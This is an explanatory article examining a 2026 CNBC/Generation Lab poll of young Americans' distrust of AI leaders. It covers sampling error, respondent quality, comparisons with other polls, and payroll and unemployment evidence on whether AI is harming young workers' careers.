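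This formula doesn't account for weighting. When some answers count more than others, the result depends more on fewer people and is less stable. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance, and the margin of error grows with its square root. A design effect of 1.5 would raise the survey's margin to 3.6 points, and one of 2 would raise it to 4.2 points, the same as for a random sample of 544 people.

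Correcting a small imbalance reduces precision only slightly. If women are 60% of a sample and half of the population, weighting by gender produces a design effect of about 1.04. Weighting Weiss's sample by gender would produce a design effect of about 1.5, before any correction for other traits.

If the CNBC survey's design effect is similar to those of three other polls, its margin of error would be between 3.3 and 4.0 points. Change Research (2023) recruited 1,033 registered voters aged 18 to 34 through social media ads and text messages, much as Generation Lab recruits its panel. Its stated margin of 3.4 points, which allows for weighting, implies a design effect of about 1.2. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) had 2,018 respondents aged 18 to 29, and its margin of 2.74 points implies a design effect of about 1.6. AP-NORC's *State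 of the Facts 2026* (2026) polled 1,036 adults of all ages, and its margin of 4.1 points implies a design effect of about 1.8.

Generation Lab's margins evidently don't include this adjustment. The firm weighted the answers of 2,027 people in its poll for Voters of Tomorrow, but the stated margin of 2.13 points is smaller than the 2.18 points the simple formula gives.

### Could the ranking be due to chance?

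Comparing two leaders requires a different formula, because the same people rated both. Someone who trusted both men or neither adds nothing to the gap between them. If *b* is the share who trusted only the first leader, *c* the share who trusted only the second, and *n* the number of respondents, the margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) ÷ *n*).

The press reports give each leader's total but not *b* and *c*, which depend on how many people trusted both leaders. The table therefore uses several assumed amounts of overlap for two pairs of leaders ranked next to each other. Overlap means the share of people trusting the lower-ranked leader who also trusted the higher-ranked one. The figures in brackets assume a design effect of 1.5.

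| Overlap | Margin for Thiel's 2-point lead over Karp | Margin for Nadella's 4-point lead over Altman |
|---|---|---|
| As expected if the two answers were unrelated (21% and 35%) | 3.4 (4.1) | 3.9 (4.8) |
| 50% | 2.7 (3.3) | 3.5 (4.3) |
| 80% | 1.8 (2.3) | 2.4 (2.9) |
| 100% | 0.8 (1.0) | 1.2 (1.4) |

Thiel's lead over Karp, 21% to 19%, could easily be chance. It exceeds its margin of error only if at least three-quarters of the people who trusted Karp also trusted Thiel, or at least 85% with a design effect of 1.5. That much overlap is possible, since both men are at Palantir, but checking it would require the individual answers. Both shares are also rounded, so the unrounded lead could be anywhere from one to three points.

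Nadella's lead over Altman is more secure. It just exceeds the margin of error even if trust in one man is unrelated to trust in the other, and the margin would be smaller if people who trust one technology executive are more likely to trust another, as they probably are. With a design effect of 1.5, the lead would exceed the margin only if at least about 57% of those who trusted Altman also trusted Nadella. Altman's seven-point lead over Amodei exceeds its margin however many people trusted both men, even with a design effect of 2. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that gap, but unfamiliarity with Amodei's name could.

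### Careless and fake respondents

None of these margins accounts for insincere answers, a known problem in opt-in polls, which use non-probability samples like Generation Lab's. In December 2023, one such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When researchers asked a randomly recruited panel the same question a month later, only 3% agreed, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). In the first poll, 48% of young respondents said abortion should be illegal in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in the second.

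Pew Research Center attributes such gaps to "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the reward. Some may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. In a 2022 test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost nobody has.

Generation Lab's checks on phones and devices should make it harder for one person to join under several identities, but genuine respondents can still answer without reading the questions.

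Careless answers could either hide distrust or exaggerate it. Suppose that 10% of respondents clicked at random and half of them chose "don't trust". They would contribute five points to Karp's 81%. The other 76 points would come from the remaining 90% of the sample, so 84% of that group would distrust him. The same calculation raises Nadella's distrust share from 65% to 67%. Random clicking hides some of the distrust in both results because it pulls them towards 50%. Careless respondents would exaggerate distrust only if they tended to pick "don't trust", perhaps by clicking the same answer for all nine names.

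Estimates of unusual behaviour are more prone to this kind of error. If the misprinted result means that 26% of respondents traded on prediction markets in the past month, that figure is more doubtful than the survey's results on trust.

Respondents could also have an AI model fill in the questionnaire. The 2023 description of Generation Lab's method mentions no check for this, and verifying a phone number wouldn't catch a genuine panel member who did it. An implausible claim about submarines probably wouldn't reveal the model's use either, because the model could choose common answers. This could raise or lower the measured trust in AI leaders, depending on the model and its instructions.

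Opt-in polls are also less accurate on ordinary facts than polls that recruit people at random. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three online surveys of each kind and finds that the opt-in samples had large errors for 18- to 29-year-olds. But random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy. Verasight cites an analysis of 355 polls from the 2020 election campaign in which the 81 polls with random samples missed by six points on average, more than the others did, and all 81 overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Verasight sells surveys and has an interest in this argument, and those polls covered voters of all ages.

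### How recruitment changes the answers

Even when young people answer sincerely, poll results depend on how the pollster finds them. In summer 2024, the progressive polling project Navigator Research surveyed 4,000 registered voters aged 18 to 34, reaching 800 by each of five methods. It weighted each group separately to match the same population on characteristics including education and recalled vote. The table uses figures from Navigator Research's *Young Americans* (2024).

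| Method | Rated the economy negatively | Unfavourable view of Biden | Unfavourable view of Trump | Agreed with progressive positions (average of eight issues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 79% | 65% | 59% | 59% |
| Text message | 81% | 76% | 58% | 59% |
| Online panel, matched to voter records | 78% | 62% | 56% | 61% |
| Online panel, not matched | 73% | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Social media | 53% | 52% | 51% | 60% |

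Bennett (2024), in *Younger Americans Share Similar Issue Attitudes By Survey Mode*, emphasizes the last column, where the method made almost no difference on average. Gun laws were an exception, with 46% of those reached by phone and 65% of those recruited on social media supporting stronger ones. Asking whether people trust Sam Altman is more like asking what they think of Biden than asking about abortion or taxes, and views of Biden varied by 24 points between methods.

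The people recruited on social media were the most positive about the economy and both politicians. If Generation Lab's panel were similarly positive, the survey would understate distrust. But the social media group was also the most Democratic, and a Democrat was president in 2024, so a similar group might be unusually negative under Trump. Party can't explain the whole difference, because the unmatched online panel was almost as Democratic and rated the economy negatively far more often.

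Generation Lab combines these methods by recruiting through ads and sending its surveys by text and email, so none of the five rows matches it exactly. The party balance of its Axios sample is mildly reassuring, because Democrats led Republicans by 11 points (37% to 26%), the same lead as in Navigator's five groups combined.

### Which findings would survive a biased sample?

The survey's bias can't be calculated from the published results, but the next table shows whether each finding would still hold if the sample had exaggerated it by 5 or 10 percentage points. Where a finding compares two answers, the table moves 5% or 10% of respondents from the first answer to the second.

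| Finding | Published | Corrected for 5 points of bias | Corrected for 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust Karp | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| Distrust Nadella | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Slow down or speed up data centre construction | 60% vs 15% | 55% vs 20% | 50% vs 25% |
| AI will hurt or help my career | 45% vs 10% | 40% vs 15% | 35% vs 20% |
| AI should not be regulated | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| The federal government or an independent expert body should set the rules | 40% vs 36% | 35% vs 41% | 30% vs 46% |

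The main finding would still hold after a correction of 10 points. A majority would choose "don't trust" for each of the nine leaders, and Nadella's distrust share would stay just above 50% even after subtracting another four points for sampling error. Opponents of regulation would remain a small minority, and pessimists about AI and careers would still outnumber optimists. Those who want to slow down data centres would no longer be a clear majority, but they would still outnumber the other side two to one. Even five points of bias would be enough to erase the preference for federal rules over an expert body.

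Sampling bias could change the ranking more easily, because it may not affect every leader equally. Too many Democrats in the sample would probably lower measured trust in Musk and Thiel more than in Nadella. Five-point errors in opposite directions could reverse Altman's lead over Amodei, but not Nadella's 16-point lead over Karp.

Errors can exceed 10 points, as they did in the polls on the Holocaust and abortion. Young people would be evenly split on Nadella only if the survey were off by 15 points, all towards distrust. For Musk and Zuckerberg, the close match with Pew's randomly recruited panel is some evidence against an error that large. Pew asked a different question on a different date, so the match may be partly luck, but a badly skewed sample would be unlikely to produce it for both men.

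## Do other polls find the same distrust of AI and its leaders?

Other polls from 2026 also find that few young Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that young adults have quickly become more negative about the technology. But polls that let people stay neutral give much less lopsided results for AI companies and their leaders than the CNBC survey does.

### AI companies and their leaders as a group

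On 6 May 2026, the research company Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whether they agreed with 32 statements about US AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, the lowest share for any of the 16 positive statements (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

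If nobody agreed with both, 70% of those who took a side (28 out of 40) were negative. That is close to the CNBC survey's average distrust share for the nine leaders, about 73%. Both polls may have measured the same opinion, with Morning Consult letting people without a view decline to take a side. The comparison is rough because Morning Consult surveyed adults of all ages.

Morning Consult also asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly, in wording much like CNBC's. AI companies had net trust of −14 points, compared with −18 for large technology companies and −28 for the federal government. The nine leaders in CNBC's survey averaged about −46. Some of that gap probably comes from the respondents' ages and the lack of a "don't know" answer in CNBC's results, but people may also judge a named executive more harshly than a company.

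In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. About 80% of young adults now have little or no trust, compared with 73% of all adults.

Gallup's respondents could express limited trust, but only 20% of the young chose "some" or more, which is below the 27% who trusted the average leader in CNBC's August survey. This is good evidence that the CNBC result isn't just a product of offering only two answers. However, Gallup's term "businesses" includes banks and supermarkets that use AI as well as the companies that develop it, so some respondents may have been thinking of frustrating customer-service chatbots.

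In March 2026, 76% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that businesses aren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, up from 73% a year earlier.

AI companies are less popular than most industries, but not the least popular. Morning Consult measures the share of people familiar with a brand who distrust it. By that measure, AI is the tenth most distrusted of 198 industries, with average distrust of 25.5%, just above social media (25.4%) and well below tobacco (32.2%). Similarly, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that most Britons have a negative view of AI firms but think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

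### Polls on Musk and Huang

Pollsters have asked about some of the nine leaders by name. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 58% of adults had an unfavourable opinion of Musk, up from 54% a year earlier, and 38% had a favourable one. Only 3% had never heard of him. In the CNBC survey, 70% of young adults said they didn't trust Musk, but that question was about AI, while Pew's was about him in general.

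Polls on Huang since August are harder to compare with the survey. He resigned in November 2026 amid an affair scandal, which YouGov covered in *Huang out*, and Nvidia's board rehired him two weeks later. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang* found that Americans were about twice as likely to call his return a bad idea as a good one.

Opposition to Huang's return doesn't show how far people trust him on AI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,633 citizens on 27–30 November and also asked about President Trump's involvement in his return and whether companies should fire chief executives for sexual relationships with employees. Someone could oppose his return for either reason and still think he would act responsibly on AI.

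### Are young adults more negative than older ones?

Dislike of AI isn't limited to the young. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters of all ages between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and found that 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, of everything voters were asked about, only Iran and the Democratic Party had a worse balance of opinion. The immigration enforcement agency ICE did slightly better than AI.

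Pew Research Center has the longest series of results broken down by age. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It most recently asked this of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

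| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

In 2024, young adults were still the least concerned group, 20 points behind those aged 65 and over. Over the next two years, concern rose by 16 points among young adults and by four among people aged 30 to 49, fell by nine among those aged 50 to 64, and didn't change among the oldest group. The total for all adults hardly moved because these changes largely offset each other.

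In a Euronews article that set Pew's results beside the CNBC survey, Lahiri (2026) described the share of concerned adults as "up sharply" from 37% in 2021 to 52%. That is true, but the whole rise had happened by 2023. Lahiri also described unease as more pronounced among younger people. Their concern is slightly above the average for all adults, but people aged 65 and over are the most concerned.

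Gallup's results suggest that young adults became more negative than average a little earlier. In 2023, 30% of 18- to 29-year-olds said AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. By 2025 their share was five points above that figure (36% against 31%), and in 2026 it was eight points above (47% against 39%). The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group.

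The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania got the same two percentages with a different question. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 16 June and 19 July. Of those aged 18 to 29, 47% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39% of all adults and 30% of people aged 65 and over.

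Only 213 of Annenberg's respondents were under 30, so the margin of error for that group is almost nine points. The 17-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is still too large to attribute to chance, since the margin of error for that gap is about 11 points. The five-point gap between the youngest group and people aged 30 to 49 could easily be due to chance.

In the Annenberg poll, the age gap was widest on the environment, which 67% of young adults expected AI to harm, compared with 35% of the oldest group. The gap was at least 20 points on education and on the accuracy of online news. Large majorities of every age group were pessimistic about privacy.

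Older people are more negative on some other questions. In Morning Consult's May poll, 48% of adults aged 65 and over said they don't trust AI at all, roughly double the rate among millennials (people now aged about 30 to 45). Baby boomers expected AI to have a negative effect in 10 of 11 areas of life, while millennials were positive on balance about all 11. Whether young people are more negative therefore depends on the question and on who counts as young.

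Millennials have the highest net trust of any generation in Morning Consult's figures, averaging +18 points across ten AI brands, and Gen Z adults have the lowest, at +4. Gen Z is now aged about 14 to 29, so the CNBC survey's age range of 18 to 34 includes some of both generations. If the same difference applies to the nine leaders, distrust would be higher than the published figures among respondents in their twenties and lower among those in their early thirties.

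Morning Consult has found that Gen Z trusts consumer brands less in general, which explains part of its low score. But the gap with millennials is particularly wide for AI.

Young people have also become more negative about AI. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026 for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* (Pan, 2026) reports that the share who said AI made them feel excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Anger rose by nine points to 31%. Anxiety was the most common of these feelings, at 42%, but it had barely changed.

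Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement, so someone can move to "more concerned than excited" by becoming less excited, without worrying more. Among adults under 30, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

### Heavy use and growing comfort

Many young people use AI regularly, whatever they think of it. Talev reports that 61% of the 18- to 34-year-olds in the Axios/Generation Lab poll had used ChatGPT in the past month, 48% had used Gemini and 20% had used Claude. More than half of the 14- to 29-year-olds in Gallup's study used generative AI at least weekly.

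In Annenberg's summer survey, 85% of 18- to 29-year-olds had used AI in the past month, but they weren't the heaviest users. Only 37% had used it "many times" or "almost every day", compared with 46% of people aged 30 to 49. Almost daily use among the youngest group had also fallen, from 25% in February and March to 14%. This may be because students had finished classes for the summer, although it fell among all adults too, from 22% to 16%.

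Talev also reports that 71% of young adults were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. This doesn't contradict the other polls, because the 71% includes anyone who disliked AI in 2025 and dislikes it just as much now. Up to 29% had become less comfortable, which would be more than enough to produce the 11-point rise that Gallup found in the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good.

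People who use AI more usually have a higher opinion of it. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of those who hadn't used it in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Young adults are an exception. They use AI more than people over 65 do, but are more pessimistic about it.

One explanation is that many of them use it because they feel they have to. In Gallup's Gen Z study, 52% of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI in higher education. Students can use a tool for coursework and still resent it, and their use is weak evidence of whether they trust the person who runs the company that makes it.

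### How a company can be trusted when its chief executive isn't

In Morning Consult's tracking polls, Americans aged 18 to 29 who trust ChatGPT outnumber those who distrust it by 13 points, but in the CNBC survey, more respondents distrusted Altman than trusted him, by 38 points. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation in the Axios Harris poll in May and OpenAI ranked 68th, according to Axios, but CNBC's respondents trusted Amodei less than Altman.

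Much of the contrast comes from people without an opinion. Morning Consult asked adults of all ages about five AI brands in March and April 2026. The next table compares their answers with the share of CNBC respondents who trusted the chief executives responsible for those brands. "Trust" combines the answers "a lot" and "some".

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | CNBC: trust in the chief executive |
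|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 26% (Pichai) |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 29% (Zuckerberg) |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 35% (Nadella) |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 31% (Altman) |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 24% (Amodei) |

About as many people trust OpenAI as trust Altman, and about as many trust Copilot as trust Nadella. More people trust Amodei than trust Anthropic. The polls differ in that Morning Consult reports people without an opinion separately. If everyone with no opinion of Anthropic had said they didn't trust it, its distrust share would have been above 80%, higher than Amodei's 76%.

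A reputation ranking avoids this problem because it depends on people who know a company well enough to rate it. Few Americans know Anthropic, but Morning Consult found that about 65% of those with an opinion trust it, compared with 58% for OpenAI.

Anthropic's reputation is also unusually similar across parties. Its scores among Republicans and Democrats in the Harris poll were one point apart, while OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Young voters lean left, so this gap makes it more puzzling that Altman did better than Amodei with CNBC's young respondents, unless many of them didn't know who Amodei was.

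Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the results in the table. Only 26% of young adults trusted Pichai, 12 points below the share of adults who trusted Gemini, the brand whose net trust had grown most over the previous year. The age of CNBC's respondents may explain some of that gap. But people can also trust Gemini to summarize a document without having confidence in how Google's chief executive will use his power over AI, which is what CNBC asked about.

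## Do the facts support young people's fear for their careers?

In the survey, 45% of respondents expected AI to hurt their careers and 10% expected it to help, according to TechRadar. *美媒最新调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 30% saw AI as at least somewhat helpful to their careers, so the remaining 45% in TechRadar's figures may not all have been neutral.

Both figures could be right if the question offered several degrees of help. Perhaps 10% chose the strongest answer and another 20% a milder one, leaving 25% who expected no effect or didn't know. The article's figures on regulation and data centres match TechRadar's, which is some reason to believe its 30%, but neither outlet lists the full set of answers. If the 30% is right, pessimists outnumbered optimists by three to two, a much smaller lead than 45 to 10.

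### What young people expect

The 45% is in line with other polls of young people about their own prospects. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) asked 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 whether AI would create more opportunities for them or take opportunities away. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll of spring 2026, 42% of Gen Z and 33% of millennials expected AI to harm their job opportunities and wages. Gallup, like McClain and Park, asked about jobs nationwide and got much more pessimistic answers.

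| Poll | Age group | Subject of the question | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC/Generation Lab, August 2026 | 18–34 | Own career | 45% | 10% (possibly 30%) |
| Harvard, November 2025 | 18–29 | Own opportunities | 44% | 14% |
| Axios Harris, spring 2026 | Gen Z | Own job opportunities and wages | 42% | Not reported |
| Gallup, 2026 | 18–29 | Number of US jobs over 10 years | 75% | 5% |
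| Pew, June 2026 | 18–29 | Number of US jobs over 20 years | 73% | 5% (all adults) |

A young person can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still think their own is safe, as a trainee nurse might well do. The 73% and 75% figures therefore don't measure the share of young people who fear for their own careers.

Wording affects responses even within a single poll. In Harvard's poll, 59% called AI a threat to their job prospects, while 44% expected it to take opportunities away from them. It is easier to agree that AI is a threat because a threat is something that might happen. More respondents considered AI a threat than outsourcing jobs abroad (48%) or immigration (31%).

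The questions about US jobs are more useful for measuring change, because Pew and Gallup have each repeated theirs. The share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% over two years in Pew's surveys and from 62% to 75% over one year in Gallup's. Young adults were less pessimistic than middle-aged adults in Pew's 2024 survey but are now about as pessimistic.

In a May 2026 CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll, 56% of students and 39% of workers said AI had made them more pessimistic about the job market (SurveyMonkey, 2026). Students who said this could still expect good careers for themselves. But 10% of students said they had already switched their field of study because of AI, and 29% said they were considering it.

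When SurveyMonkey asked workers for the biggest threat to their job security, 42% named the economy and 17% named AI. Questions that mention only AI don't show that more workers see the economy as the bigger threat. In response to an Axios/Generation Lab poll question that didn't mention AI, 78% of young adults said finding a job today would be very or somewhat difficult.

### Jobs already lost to AI

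The same Axios poll asked about job losses that had already happened. Talev reports that only 3% said an employer had replaced them with AI, while 24% knew someone who had been replaced and 61% knew nobody who had. Talev's headline figure of 27% combines the first two groups.

Talev says the actual share of jobs lost to AI seems smaller than 27%. It almost certainly is, but respondents didn't claim otherwise, and many people can know the same person who lost a job. If 3% of people have lost a job to AI and you know nine people, the chance that at least one of the nine has lost a job this way is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%. Real friendships aren't random, and most people know more than nine others, but the calculation shows that 24% doesn't indicate exaggeration.

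Another survey also produced a figure of about 3%. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the same week whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, about 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion they thought was related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

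Neither 3% figure is very reliable. In the Axios poll, 3% is about 32 people, and a few careless respondents could account for much of that. People who lose a job also don't always know why, because an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or use AI to do the work without mentioning it.

A bigger limitation for young people is that both surveys cover only jobs that people once had. They would not count a graduate who couldn't find work because AI had eliminated the vacancy. Detecting that kind of harm requires employment records.

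### The Stanford payroll study

The most influential evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

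They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer service, for example, are highly exposed. Then they compared employment growth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment in the whole sample grew by 6%.

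Without adjusting for changes at each firm, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* gave a headline figure of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and an update a few months later (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised it to 16%. Both of those figures came from a statistical model that did adjust for changes at each firm, so comparing them with the 19% can make the gap look as if it has grown faster than it has.

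Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations weren't leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. This fits with how few people told pollsters that AI had replaced them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help them work. They classified the occupations using data from Anthropic on what people ask its Claude models to do. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, and it is harder to explain by a general slowdown in office jobs.

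Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, so the study doesn't show that 19% of young people are missing from the workforce. The gap could even overstate the number of lost opportunities. If exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but five who wanted exposed jobs had to take less exposed ones, employment would be 95 in the exposed occupations and 105 in the others. The gap would be about 10%, although nobody would be out of work.

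It also covers only part of the survey's age range. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The gap was about 18 percentage points for ages 22 to 25, 5 to 7 for ages 26 to 30 (depending on which firms they included), and 1 to 3 for ages 31 to 34. The gap for the oldest group could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives much less support to the career fears of a 33-year-old in the CNBC survey than to those of a 23-year-old.

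### Is AI the cause?

Occupations exposed to AI also tend to be office jobs that pay well, require a degree and can be done from home. Anything else that hurt such jobs after 2022 could produce the same pattern, and several other things happened at about the same time.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work had become common, and managers find it harder to train a beginner they rarely meet. The pandemic also disrupted the education of people about to enter the job market.

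Economists try to separate these causes by comparing occupations that are alike in one respect but differ in exposure to AI. If remote work were the whole explanation, exposed jobs should have done no worse than other jobs with equal scope for remote work. The next table shows how the Stanford estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds changes after adjusting for such factors. It compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms that were in the data from January 2018. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

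| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | ±7 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | ±9 |
| Education | 9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. This test may miss effects on office work, because its measure of how strongly rates affect each occupation predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked.

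The cutback in technology hiring doesn't explain much either, since leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the results, and leaving out technology firms makes them only slightly smaller. Remote work explains a little, but even among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, young people's employment grew more slowly in the ones more exposed to AI.

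Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the result is consistent with anything from a 19-point shortfall to a small gain. AI may still explain some of the gap, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If degrees matter only because AI can do what graduates do, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The smaller estimate is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling for other reasons, but the payroll data can't show which is the case.

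The other main dispute is over when the decline began. The Harvard economist David Deming thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). ChatGPT can't have caused a decline that started in mid-2022. But remote work had spread two years earlier, so rising interest rates fit the timing at least as well.

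The Stanford data also show an earlier decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by about November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. A return to normal can't explain the other 17, which came later.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two-point difference could be due to chance. The firms in the ADP sample are larger than the typical firm and include relatively few shops and restaurants, so the 19% may not apply to the whole country.

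Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised study. They add that Census Bureau records show broadly similar patterns by age and industry. The slowdown therefore probably isn't limited to ADP's clients, but its size and cause remain uncertain.

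Other researchers have compared firms instead of occupations. Fortune (2026) reports that junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI, according to a Harvard working paper covering 62 million workers. This approach comes closer to observing AI in use, but companies choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already have been planning to employ fewer juniors.

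### Graduate unemployment in 2026

If AI were shutting many graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should rise, and it has. The New York Fed put the rate for recent graduates at 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 5.3% the quarter before. It was still 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, when 41.5% of employed recent graduates had jobs that don't require a degree, according to Quartz (2026). In May, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) compared a graduate rate of 5.6% with 4.2% for all workers. The two rates had been nearly identical four years earlier.

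However, young graduates' advantage in the job market was shrinking before ChatGPT. Researchers at the Cleveland Fed found that the gap between their unemployment rate and that of young people without a degree has narrowed slowly since 2008, except for a brief period in the pandemic, HR Dive reports. AI could have sped up that trend but can't have started it.

Graduates under 29 had an average unemployment rate of 3.7% in 2022–2025, compared with 3.1% in 2017–2019. Economists at the New York Fed estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the increase, according to The Daily Upside. The later period includes 2022 and 2023, when few employers used AI much, so the average would hide an effect that appeared only recently.

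In the newest study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such an effect among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026 and compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, because many graduates start looking for work in June, which makes their unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

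They found no spike. They also checked whether recent graduates had done worse than older graduates or young people without a degree, since a weak economy would hurt all three groups but AI might hit new graduates hardest. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't risen significantly compared with either group. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added almost two points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

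This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but it doesn't refute the Stanford study. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, so their baseline would already include part of any harm that had built up steadily since 2023. The household survey also includes few people of this age, which makes moderate changes hard to detect. Most importantly, hiring in exposed occupations can fall a long way without raising unemployment if people find other work, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed.

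Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, which supports the New York Fed's explanation more than the Stanford one.

Nearly all of this is happening in a slow job market. Since 2022, in every age group in the ADP data, employers have hired fewer people and fewer have left their jobs. This is hardest on those who don't yet have a job. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that US employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, while overall unemployment was 4.2%. It also reports that Anthropic, whose chief executive is one of the nine leaders, found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations.

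### Harm over a whole career

The evidence so far makes it plausible that AI has made it harder for some people in their early twenties to get a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. It doesn't come close to showing that AI has harmed the careers of 45% of young Americans. But respondents were making a prediction, and most have more than 30 years of work ahead. The payroll data cover three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, during which the technology and its use at work have changed quickly.

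Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether the gap will widen. In earlier waves of new technology, employment held up and real wages rose in the long run, but some people can do badly even when the workforce as a whole does well. A 24-year-old who spends two years in an unrelated job, for example, may never catch up with someone who started their career on time.

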